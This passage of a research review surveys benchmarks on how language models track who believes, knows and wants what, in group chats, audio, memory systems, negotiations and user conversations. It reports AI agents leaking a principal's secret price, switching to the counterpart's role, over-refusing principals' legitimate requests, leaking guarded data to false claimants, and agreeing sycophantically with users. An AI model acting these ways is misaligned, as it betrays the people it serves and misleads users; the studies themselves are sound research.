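| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.6% | 25.3% |

The gap is large, but the scores for nested sources understate how well the models tell people's views apart. Murzaku and Rambow sorted DeepSeek-R1's errors on nested sources. In 123 cases the model gave the wrong source, often because it credited the author with someone else's view or mishandled a pronoun such as "it". In another 150 it missed an event or added one, which has more to do with FactBank's complicated definition of an event than with attribution. In the remaining 53 it got the commitment wrong, such as by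 treating a purchase as real or probable when someone had only offered to buy something. Wrong sources were still the largest single category, since missed and added events count separately. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a weak guide to what the best models can do now.

### Who was there to hear it

People come and go during a group conversation, so what each person knows depends on which parts they heard. A story may state outright that Carlos did not see the apple move, but in a conversation the only clue that someone missed something may be that she said she was going to get a coffee.

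*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 256 conversations, written by a language model and checked by people, in which characters leave and return while the others keep talking. In one of them, Kailey goes for coffee and Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey has no belief about the breed, unlike Sally, who has a false belief about her marble. In some conversations, as *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) points out, the others tell the returning character what they missed, so a model cannot assume that anyone who left is uninformed.

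For each such fact, Kim and colleagues asked several questions that depend on the same reasoning:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.)
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? (It gives a list of names, then a yes or no for each person.)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (It again gives a list, then a yes or no for each person.)

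The last question is in principle easier than the second, because it states the fact and asks only who heard it. By design, the wrong answers about Kailey's belief share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so a model that looks for matching words will tend to fail.

Kim and colleagues compared models with people on sets of questions, each set about one fact. To get credit for a set, a model or person had to answer every type of question correctly, not counting the one that asked for a belief in their own words. Graduate students did this for 87.5% of the 32 sets they were given. GPT-4's best result, with a prompt to reason step by step, was 26.6% in June 2023, and by October the same version scored 14.8%. Models often picked the right belief for Kailey and then listed her among the people who knew the breed. Kim and colleagues called such successes illusory. When models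 listed who knew something, they more often included people who had missed it than left out people who knew. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the first error but made most models more likely to leave out people who knew.

Those results are now out of date. *XToM* (2025) translated FANToM's short conversations into several languages, and a late-2024 version of GPT-4o answered 81% to 94% of the belief questions correctly, depending on the language and the prompt. The best recent evidence comes from *ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026), which tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at its maximum reasoning effort. *ABACUS* paired questions about a fact someone had heard with questions about a fact the same person had missed. A model that always assumed people knew everything would get half of the questions right, but would never get both questions in a pair right.

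| Kimi K3's task | Single questions right | Both questions in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the person believes | 84.5% | 70% |
| Say whether the person knows a given fact | 73.0% | 50% |
| Say whether the person could answer a question | 73.5% | 52% |

Kimi K3 clearly uses information about who heard what, but it often gets one half of a pair wrong. As in 2023, the question about belief is the easiest, and it is unclear why, since answering it should require knowing what the person heard.

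Some of the difficulty lies in organising the steps. Wang and Zang had Kimi K3 write short programs that break a problem into simpler questions, which a much smaller model called Kev-4B then answers. One program, written for stories in which something changes, asks what the character believed at first, what is true now, and whether the character noticed the change. It scores each possible answer *a* as

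s(a) = (1 − w) · p₀(a) + w · p₁(a)

where p₀ is the probability that the character believed *a* at first, p₁ is the probability that *a* is true now, and *w* is the probability that the character noticed. If *w* is near 0, the old belief wins. With programs of this kind, Kev-4B's score on FANToM's belief pairs rose from 26% to 79%, which is better than Kimi K3 did by reasoning through the whole question. But it got only 46% of the pairs about who knows a given fact. Splitting up the problem helps a model to work out a belief, but deciding whether someone took in a piece of information is still hard.

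Scores on different versions of FANToM are not comparable. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) had models answer with only an option's label. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 72.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 61.8%, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 77.6%. In *XToM*, a slightly later GPT-3.5 got only 44% of the belief questions right on the first set of conversations listed. The mix of questions and the answer format can evidently matter more than three years of progress in models. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but even strong ones still make mistakes about who heard what, at least in some formats.

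### Which voice, and which person

Many conversations reach a model as sound, and it can then credit a claim to the wrong person in two ways. It makes a hearing error when it attaches words to the wrong voice, and a reasoning error when it names the wrong person despite having a correct transcript with every turn labelled. A text-only model cannot make hearing errors, but its transcript will contain any that the transcription software made.

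Shih, Kuan and colleagues (2026), in *MP-Bench*, provide the clearest separation of the two. They generated spoken discussions among three people with distinct voices and asked questions such as who disagreed with Jack. In a second task, a game with teams and rules, a model had to work out from who had just spoken whether it was its own turn. They gave the same material to Gemini-3.1-Pro in three forms:

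| What the model received | Questions about the discussion | Whether to speak in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript without speaker labels | 5% | 49% |
| Transcript with labels such as "Speaker 1" | 87% | 98% |
| Recording | 73% | 53% |

In the game, where guessing would score 50%, the model was almost perfect with labels but close to chance with the recording, so nearly all of the difficulty was in hearing. In the discussions, the model lost 14 percentage points when it had to listen, and it got 13% of the questions wrong even with a labelled transcript. Shih and colleagues kept only questions that a language model could answer with speakers' names but not without them, which partly explains the gap between the first two rows. The ten voice assistants that reply in real time did far worse than Gemini-3.1-Pro on the discussions. The best scored 33%, and GPT-Realtime scored 14%.

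Weaker models also make many reasoning errors. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) contains almost 13,000 questions about recordings of dinner parties, business meetings, the television series *Friends* and other conversations, cut into pieces of one to three and a half minutes. Some questions ask for a detail, such as a place or an object. Others ask whether the person who said or did one thing is the same person who said or did another. Given a perfect transcript divided by speaker, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.8% of the first kind correctly but only 57.9% of the second, where guessing would score 50%. Mistral-7B scored 87.2% and 54.1%. These errors can't come from mishearing, because the models were given the transcript. A model can often find a detail without knowing who mentioned it, so high scores on the first kind are little evidence that it can track who said what.

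Kwon and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that current models remain largely incapable of reasoning about who said what, and that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They gave the perfect transcript to only two models, both small. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 65.4% on the same-person questions using an automatic transcript containing errors, which is better than either small model did with the perfect one. Gemini-3.1-Pro's 87% on labelled transcripts in MP-Bench also suggests that stronger models make fewer such errors, though the questions were different.

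A model that answers correctly may still be guessing who spoke from what was said. In a meeting, for example, the person who asks about the budget is probably the one who later complains about costs. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested for this by altering real recordings, using a speech synthesiser to change the voice of one remark to another participant's while keeping the words the same. The right answer changes with the voice, so a model that attends only to the words will give the same answer for both versions and get one wrong.

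Lee and colleagues tested 20 speech models on 887 clips. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best, averaging 88.8%. For questions that require reasoning about speakers, it scored 89% to 96% on the unaltered versions, but it answered both the unaltered and altered versions correctly only 48% to 54% of the time. By the same measures, GPT-4o's audio model fell from 54–80% to 16–17%.

The sound of the synthetic remarks contained the information needed to tell the speakers apart, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did not use it reliably. People checked each altered clip, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained by Lee and colleagues did better than Gemini on two of the three kinds of pair. On questions about which remarks came from the same person, it got 71% of the pairs right, compared with Gemini's 48%. Lee and colleagues trained it on clips with swapped voices and rewarded it for first writing out the conversation with a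 tag for each speaker. Researchers could test text-only models similarly by swapping the names on two messages and checking whether the answer changes.

### The same person in the next meeting

An assistant that keeps records over months also has to recognise that the woman in Tuesday's meeting is the one who promised a report the week before. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested how well eight transcription systems do this, including their own, ThyVoice. They used 129 office meetings with 12 recurring speakers and about 30% overlapping speech, the same meetings with added noise, and two long dinner parties cut into five-minute pieces.

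Their measure starts from a standard error rate for transcripts divided by speaker:

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words in each speaker's part, and N is the number of words people actually said. The usual version matches a system's labels to the real people separately for each meeting, so the system isn't penalized if "Speaker 2" is Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday. Vispute and colleagues also computed a version in which each label must refer to the same person in every meeting.

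| System | Meetings, labels matched afresh | Meetings, one identity throughout | Dinner parties, labels matched afresh | Dinner parties, one identity throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 35.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 74.2% |
| OpenAI | 47.2% | 61.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| SE-DiCoW | 25.6% | 32.2% | 56.9% | 83.9% |

The error rate of about a third in meetings comes mostly from wrong or missing words, not from words credited to the wrong person. ElevenLabs had an error rate of about 30% on the clear meetings even when the scoring ignored who was speaking. The increase when speakers are counted is a better guide to how well a system identifies them. For ElevenLabs, it was under 3 percentage points in the meetings but 30 points at the dinner parties. Some systems also treat one speaker as several. PyannoteAI's combination of transcription and voice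 recognition produced 75 identities for the 12 speakers in the clear recordings.

These are all errors of hearing, but they matter to a text-only model because they end up in its input. If the transcript lists Ana as the speaker when Ben makes a promise, a model that reads it perfectly will still remind Ana instead of Ben. Vispute and colleagues left it to future work to measure how often such errors reach summaries or lists of action items.

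### Long chats and the notes made from them

In a written group chat, each message arrives with its author's name, so an assistant does not have to work out from audio who said what. But the chat may be too long to process in full for every question. The assistant may then rely on a memory system, which turns messages into shorter notes as they arrive and retrieves a few of them later. These notes can leave out who said something or overwrite one person's view with another's.

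Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, tested such systems on long, computer-generated workplace chats in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. The right answer can depend on who is asking. "Token", for example, is a piece of text to a language researcher and a login credential to a system designer. GPT-5 answered the questions from whatever each system retrieved. Three of the results show the pattern:

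| System | All questions | Decisions that changed | Words whose meaning depends on the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, the best memory system overall | 46.0% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 25.7% | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| Keyword search over the original messages | 43.2% | 25.2% | 14.2% |

The best system was wrong on 54% of the questions. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a competent search-based system had failed, so this is not the error rate to expect in ordinary use. The questions also test dates and chains of evidence, so the figure doesn't measure misattribution alone. The comparison between systems is more informative. Plain keyword search beat four of the five memory systems, which suggests that turning messages into notes often removes information needed to answer the questions.

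Depending on the memory system, GPT-5 did not receive the necessary message for 41% to 79% of the questions that had an answer in the chat. It received the message and still answered wrongly for only 7% to 24%. However, questions about words with several meanings remained hard even when GPT-5 had the right message. Yang and colleagues blame two design choices that memory systems carry over from single-user chats. The systems use a person's identity to separate stored data but not to interpret what a note means, and when two statements conflict, they replace the older one. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) likewise warns that existing memory methods may not preserve who wrote which message.

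Replacing the older statement makes sense when one person corrects themselves, but it fails when two people disagree or when one of them has missed the news. In Priya's chat, a memory system might replace "the meeting is at 3" with "the meeting is at 5". The new note is true and is enough to book the room, but an assistant with only this note cannot work out that Tom still expects to meet at 3. It would need both of Priya's messages, in order, and the notice that Tom had left before the second.

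## Whose goals an AI agent pursues

Even an assistant that only answers questions needs to know who believes and wants what. An AI agent that books, buys or negotiates must infer what each party wants, remember which party wants it, and also act for its principal, the party it is meant to serve.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses the example of an agent selling a used car. Suppose the seller, Lena, is asking $15,000 and has told her agent in confidence that she would accept $12,000. The buyer, Marco, has told his own agent that he can pay up to $14,000. Marco's agent asks for the lowest price Lena would accept, and Lena's agent replies "$12,000".

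The reply is true, and Lena's agent had to keep track of whose limit it was to give it. If asked, the agent would probably also say that Marco wants to pay as little as possible. It has inferred both goals and remembered whose they are, but its reply helped Marco, who might otherwise have paid up to $2,000 more. Marco's agent would make the same mistake if it revealed that he can pay $14,000. *Loyal Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an honest answer can help the other side and harm the principal.

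A formula in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* helps to separate the three tasks. The agent chooses the permitted action *a* that maximises

Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action suits person *i*, and wᵢ is the priority the agent should give that person. Inferring goals means estimating each U, and remembering them means attaching each U to the right person. Serving depends on the weights. Lena's agent should give all the weight to Lena, but it still needs a good estimate of what Marco wants in order to bargain with him.

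There are also limits on how an agent may pursue a goal. Lena's agent, for example, should not lie about the car's history to get a better price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) takes five duties from the law on human agents: loyalty, staying within the authority granted, confidentiality, making no false claims, and diligence. The share of negotiations that end in agreement doesn't measure whether an agent fulfils these duties, because a sale at $12,000 counts as an agreement even if Lena's agent revealed her limit to Marco's side.

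It may also be unclear who the principal is. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose operator has secretly instructed it to favour certain sellers. Such an agent works partly for the operator, and may do so without mixing up whose goals are whose. An observer therefore needs to know an agent's instructions before concluding that it has lost track of whom it serves.

### Reading what negotiators want

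*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of inferring goals. It used 395 written negotiations in which pairs of people played campsite neighbours dividing food, water and firewood. After each round, a model had to rank the three items by how much each person wanted them (desire) and say how each person thought the other would rank them (belief). The model also had to identify the purpose of particular remarks, such as building rapport or finding out what the other person needed (intention).

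GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, correctly answered 63% of the questions about desires and 58% of those about beliefs, while people correctly answered 91% of each. Claude 2.1 did best of the models on intentions, with an F1 score of 40%, compared with 84% for people. Models were especially poor at following changes. GPT-4 identified the desires correctly throughout a negotiation only 18% of the time, compared with 75% for people.

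These are 2023 models, and some of their errors had little to do with reasoning about other minds. GPT-4 sometimes named the items that a person wanted most and least, then failed to put the remaining item in between. When Chan and colleagues asked about each rank separately instead of all three together, its score on desires fell from 63% to 40%.

The belief questions may also be easier than they seem. In the sample negotiation that Chan and colleagues print, each person's belief about the other's ranking always matches the ranking the other has expressed. A model could therefore answer correctly by reporting what the other person wants, without considering what anyone believes. A harder test would include a negotiator who misunderstands or bluffs.

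Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their models only observed other people's negotiations. *XToM* extended the test to more languages and newer models, but they were still observers. How well a model does as an observer is a poor guide to how well it negotiates. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) illustrates this with a model that correctly infers that its partner wants firewood, then offers water when told simply to continue the negotiation. This failure resembles the gap Riemer and colleagues found between predicting an opponent's move and responding to it.

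### Working for several people at once

A shared assistant may take instructions from several people whose wishes conflict. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models in three simulated office settings. In the first, people with different levels of authority give instructions that sometimes clash. A chief executive might halt work on a new product while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about the progress. The model has to choose which requests to accept and, in a separate set of cases, carry them out.

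In the access-control setting, the model guards information such as a salary database. It should answer authorised users and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim permission. In the meeting setting, it has to find a time that suits every required participant, some of whom mention their constraints only when asked.

| Model | Choosing requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Withholding from unauthorised users | Answering authorised users | Meetings arranged |
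|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 92% | 98% | 93% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 93% | 91% | 84% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 93% | 99% | 74% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 89% | 99.9% | 60% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% | 82% | 59% | 23% |

The strongest models were good at choosing between conflicting requests, but they carried them out less accurately than compatible ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% when the requests were compatible to 87% when they conflicted. It almost never leaked information, but in about 40% of cases it failed to give authorised users information they were entitled to. Some models got worse at withholding information as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91% in the tenth.

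One control experiment repeated the access-control conversations with only one person talking to the model. GPT-5.2 answered lone authorised users 99.5% of the time, up from 60% when other people were present, but it also leaked information to 32% of lone attackers, up from none. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B changed in the same directions but by less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at withholding information when the attacker was alone. A model's treatment of a person can therefore depend on who else is present, even when that person's rights are the same.

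Another control gave the most junior job titles the highest stated authority. Three of the four models tested followed the stated authority about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 percentage points worse, so it seems to have partly assumed that senior people take priority.

Arranging meetings was the hardest task. When a single organiser spoke for all the participants, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models tested. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* concludes that keeping track of separate principals is the main difficulty. That is plausible, but the model also no longer had to negotiate with several people, which may account for some of the gain. Using a weaker model to simulate the participants lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

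A low score does not show which task a model got wrong, as a failure by Llama 3 70B illustrates. A participant called Rupert said that he could not meet on Wednesday at 10:30 because of system maintenance. The model acknowledged Rupert's maintenance, so it had linked the constraint to the right person. It then ignored the constraint, announcing that it had found a time that suited him and booking the meeting for Wednesday at 10:30.

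### Helping the other side

A negotiating agent acts for a principal who is usually absent, while a counterpart keeps asking it for things. Li and Shi built a benchmark of 75 such situations. They penalize an agent for leaking a secret, giving in to pressure, or hinting that the principal is desperate. They also penalize it for refusing the principal's own reasonable requests, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

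Thirteen models were tested on 36 of the situations, each with three different prompts. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs, three failed in more than half, and one was in between. The three worst models refused legitimate requests, such as the principal asking for a summary of her own notes, in 67% of runs, but leaked secrets to the other side in only 3%. In the nine best models, leaks (12%) and wrongful refusals (14%) were about equally common.

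The worst models thus failed their principals by treating them like outsiders. Qwen3-32B was in the better group and Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one, so the models did not divide by company. Li and Shi tried a prompt with rules about loyalty and extra training for small models. Both methods involved a tradeoff between leaks and wrongful refusals, and neither eliminated both problems. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone, so the company has an interest in this problem seeming important.

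### Agents that take the other side's role

An agent can also start to speak as if it were its counterpart. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, November 2025) describes conversations between pairs of AI agents, one acting for a customer and the other for a seller. In one, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had just booked a hotel room for its customer when it told the hotel's agent, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy battery cells but wrote a proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

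The team tested 66 configurations, pairing 22 customer agents with three seller agents, in more than 2,500 conversations about hotels, cars and industrial supplies, plus medical consultations. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether an agent had abandoned its role. The rate of this echoing ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most prone to it and GPT-5 among the least. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, versus 37.7% for models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average.

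The measured rate of echoing depends on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 conversations. But on another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%.

An agent can also speak like the seller and still serve the buyer. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent replied, as if it were the salesman, that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted. The customer's agent had confused its role but saved the customer $1,000. In the hotel example, the two sides had already agreed on the price when the role changed. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing undermines the principal's objectives, but testing this would require comparing the deals that agents reached with and without echoing.

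Stronger instructions about whom the agent represented reduced echoing in some models but did not eliminate it. Requiring each reply to state the agent's role in one field and give its message in another worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. This figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The team could not run the Gemini 2.5 models this way, and those include the model with the highest rates, so the 70% and 9% figures are not directly comparable.

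### Why an agent might change roles

Echoing could be a failure of attribution, in which the agent loses track of whose goals are whose. It could also come from a habit of agreeing, or from the original instructions losing influence as the conversation gets longer. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

The late onset is the best evidence for drift in long contexts. However, most of the conversations ended within ten turns, which is short for these models. The later turns are also when someone confirms the booking and says goodbye, which the hotel normally does. To separate length from stage, an experimenter could add several turns of small talk before the negotiation. The agent should then change roles at an earlier stage of the deal if length is the cause, but still at the confirmation if that is the prompt. The drift explanation fits GPT-5 and GPT-4.1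 less well, because they rarely echoed, and when they did, they typically began around turn 3 or 4.

A habit of agreeing would explain why an agent accepts a bad price. Li and Shi say agents give in to a counterpart because of the same training that makes models defer to users' opinions, although they don't test this. A habit of being the helper explains echoing better than agreement does, since nobody had asked o3 to sell batteries. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that training mostly puts models in the position of serving customers, and customer agents did echo more than seller agents in all three kinds of sale. But agents playing patients took over the doctor's role much less often, even though a doctor also provides a service.

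An unexpected discount could test whether a customer's agent is merely agreeing with the seller's agent or has adopted the seller's goals. If the seller's agent offers to lower the price, an agent that is merely agreeing will accept, while one that has adopted the seller's goals might argue for keeping the price up.

To test whether an agent has lost track of who wants what, an experimenter could copy the conversation up to just before the agent changes roles, then ask the agent whom it represents and what each side wants. Correct answers would suggest that the agent still had the information and failed to use it. An even simpler test is to check the structured replies. If an agent writes "customer" in the role field and then welcomes the hotel's agent as a guest, it cannot simply have forgotten its role.

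The agents' written reasoning contains hints that they lost track of which party was which. After its booking, one customer agent reasoned about what "the user" would care about, apparently meaning the hotel's agent, the only other party in the conversation. But written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced a reply, and Shekkizhar and colleagues did not examine activations.

### Other people's goals inside a model

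Researchers know much less about how models represent other people's goals than about how they represent beliefs. The closest work is Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (2026). Kwon knew of no earlier study that had tried to find and steer a message sender's goal inside a model. In Kwon's messages, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The final sentences are identical in both cases, and only an earlier remark shows what the sender wants.

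A linear probe identified the sender's goal perfectly in six models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, even when the earlier remark used wording absent from the probe's training data. A classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. When the sender only implied the goal, for instance by calling the birdhouse a birthday present, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time.

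Three of the models often did not act on the goal that the probe could detect. When the sender wanted recognition, they held back unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time. Steering them towards "wants recognition" raised the rate to 85% to 98%, but steering that strongly could also make a model override an explicit request for criticism. The steering direction came from a later layer than the one where the probe worked best, so it may not be exactly what the probe detected.

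Kwon's result shows that a model can infer a goal without pursuing it. It provides little evidence about whether a model remembers whose goal it is, because only the user has a goal in each conversation.

In strategic games, an opponent's payoffs are the nearest equivalent to what the opponent wants. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes to identify which of two types of opponent a model was facing. When the types differed in how often they made each move, the probes were over 75% accurate in the larger models. When the types differed in their payoffs, accuracy was below 65% and sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing. To distinguish types by their payoffs, the model had to work out how a player with those payoffs would behave and compare this with the opponent's moves, so the low accuracy may reflect the number of steps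 involved.

Li and colleagues looked directly for negotiators' desires in a model's activations. They had one copy of the model read a camping negotiation, transferred its activations into a second copy that had not read it, and asked the second copy what each negotiator wanted. With activations from the first few layers of Llama-3-8B, the second copy got around 40% of answers right for one negotiator, about the same as when the model read the negotiation normally. With activations from layer 15 onwards, it got less than 10% right.

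They conclude that models encode mental states mainly in early layers. But early activations still closely reflect the text, so the second copy may have recovered the negotiation from them and worked out the answer itself.

More is known about how models represent their own goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, used probes to recover the location an agent was trying to reach on a grid and the moves it planned. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as it wrote programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs indicated the next step before the model began to write it. When they transferred these outputs into the model as it wrote a program in another language, it wrote the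 same step there.

This goal often lasted for more than 30 tokens, which is too long for the model to have carried it forward from token to token. Each transfer to a later token uses up at least one layer, and the goal became readable only around layer 40 of 64, which left enough layers for about 24 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far. To test this, they replaced what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task description with the equivalent information from a different task. In about 94% of cases, the model switched to the other task's next step.

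If negotiating agents also keep rereading their goals, an agent could start working for its counterpart because it reads the counterpart's requests in place of its own instructions. Researchers could test this in the Llama 3.1 models, whose activations can be inspected and which echoed in roughly 10% of the conversations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran. They would first need to find the attention heads that reread goals during negotiations, since Sen Sharma and colleagues identified theirs in coding tasks. They could then measure whether those heads attend less to the agent's instructions just before it changes roles, and whether restoring what the heads read from the instructions keeps the agent working for its principal.

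## The user's beliefs and the model's agreement with them

A user's own belief can lead a model to a wrong answer even in a conversation with nobody else in it. Suppose a user writes that humans use only 10% of their brains, an example that the data scientist James Zou gives in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). Some people believe this, but it is false. The user might then ask about the fact or about the belief:

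| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of our brains do we use? | much more than 10% | "10%" |
| How much do I believe we use? | 10% | "That is a myth" |

Answering "10%" to the question about the fact would be sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear, against the evidence. A model that answers "That is a myth" to the question about the belief makes the opposite error, because it has the fact right but doesn't acknowledge that the user holds the belief. Zou reports that ChatGPT does this. A model avoids both errors if it attributes the 10% figure to the user and states the fact separately.

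Failing to acknowledge a belief can do harm even when the correction is accurate. A psychiatrist often needs to know what a patient wrongly believes, and a tutor cannot address a misconception without recognizing that the student has it.

### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a test of this with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when X was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false.

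The first version of the study covered 15 models. They acknowledged 54.4% of false beliefs that the user expressed as "I believe", compared with about 81% of those that the user attributed to someone else. A version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 extended the comparison to 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average drop in acknowledging a belief when it was false instead of true:

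| Wording | Models from before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that…" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models could evidently attribute false beliefs to people, and failed mainly when the person was the user. Training models to reason before answering did not solve the problem. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored over 90% when the user's belief was true but 14.4% when it was false (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*).

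The drop for Mary may not be small for every kind of question. In the *Mechanist* stress tests, even strong commercial models often misreported other people's stated beliefs.

### Attributing a belief or checking it

One objection to KaBLE is that the models correctly identify what the user believes and are only correcting a mistake. Nguyen and Salim (2026) provide the best test of this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten open-weight models 1,000 statements from KaBLE, half of them false, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose" and "am certain".

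In a sample of 9,000 written answers, 43% checked whether the claim was true. One user, for example, supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that it was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, then wrongly answered that the user did not suppose this. When the claim was false, answers that checked the facts were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other answers.

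Fact-checking might only accompany the error without causing it, so Nguyen and Salim added instructions about it to the prompt. These are the average scores on false claims for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

| Instruction | Beliefs acknowledged |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Check the facts first | 37.2% |
| You may or may not check the facts | 56.8% |
| Your job is not to check the facts | 80.7% |

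All three instructions mentioned that the question was about the user's stated belief. That reminder therefore cannot explain the gap between 37.2% and 80.7%.

The results for "I seriously doubt that" also support the objection. With this phrase, the models did about 14 percentage points worse when the claim was true. Someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken, so the models seem to have trouble acknowledging the user's attitude whenever the user is wrong.

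The experiment's one important weakness is that the right answer is always yes. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a preference for option A as the explanation for the scores. But an instruction that made models more inclined to say yes to anything would also raise them. Questions about things the user doesn't believe would test for this.

A smaller experiment by Nguyen and Salim does control for it. They reduced the attention from each word of the answer to the claim, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the model was asked whether the same false claims were true, to which the right answer is no, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. However, the method made little or no difference in most of the other models.

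The results for individual models show that a recent release date is no guarantee of success. Qwen 3.5 dates from 2026, and the other models in the table are older. All the scores are for false claims after "I believe":

| Model | No instruction | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35% | 87% |
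| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 33% | 96% |

Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude. Their results suggest that the objection is mostly right about the cause. The models can usually attribute the belief to the user, but they answer a different question. "No" is still a false answer to the user's question, and a model could have said yes and then added that the claim is wrong.

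KaBLE's wording may also contribute. People rarely say "I believe that X" and then ask whether they believe it, so a model could reasonably interpret the question as "Am I right?" Asking what Mary believes is much more natural, which may explain some of the difference between the "I" and "Mary" results. Zou's question about how much of the brain the user believes we use is harder to misread.

### Agreeing with the user

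Agreement is not always sycophancy, since the user may be right. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts only agreement that the user's stated belief has caused, and measures it by comparing the same question with and without that belief:

shift = rate of choosing the user's answer when the user states it − rate of choosing it otherwise

*Pander Score* (2026) adds the condition that the user has supplied no new evidence. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis, for example, is not being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also excludes warmth and empathy that don't reduce accuracy. By these definitions, telling a user "I see that you think it's 10%" is not sycophantic.

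In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a bare opinion affects seven open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, always naming a randomly chosen wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. This figure overstates sycophancy as *THESIS-MoE* defines it, because a model guessing among four options would match the user a quarter of the time anyway.

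The user's claimed expertise made almost no difference to how often the models agreed. Some users introduced themselves as novices in the subject and others as leading experts, but no model's agreement rate varied by more than 4.4% between levels.

Grammatical person mattered more. Wang and colleagues rewrote the experts' opinions in the third person, as in "A professor of computer science… and they believe". All seven models agreed more with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. The researchers suggest that models treat "I" as a personal appeal and "they" as a detached report. Together with the KaBLE results, this means that when a belief is in the first person, models are more likely to adopt it when asked for the fact and to fail to acknowledge it when asked for the belief.

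### How the user words the claim

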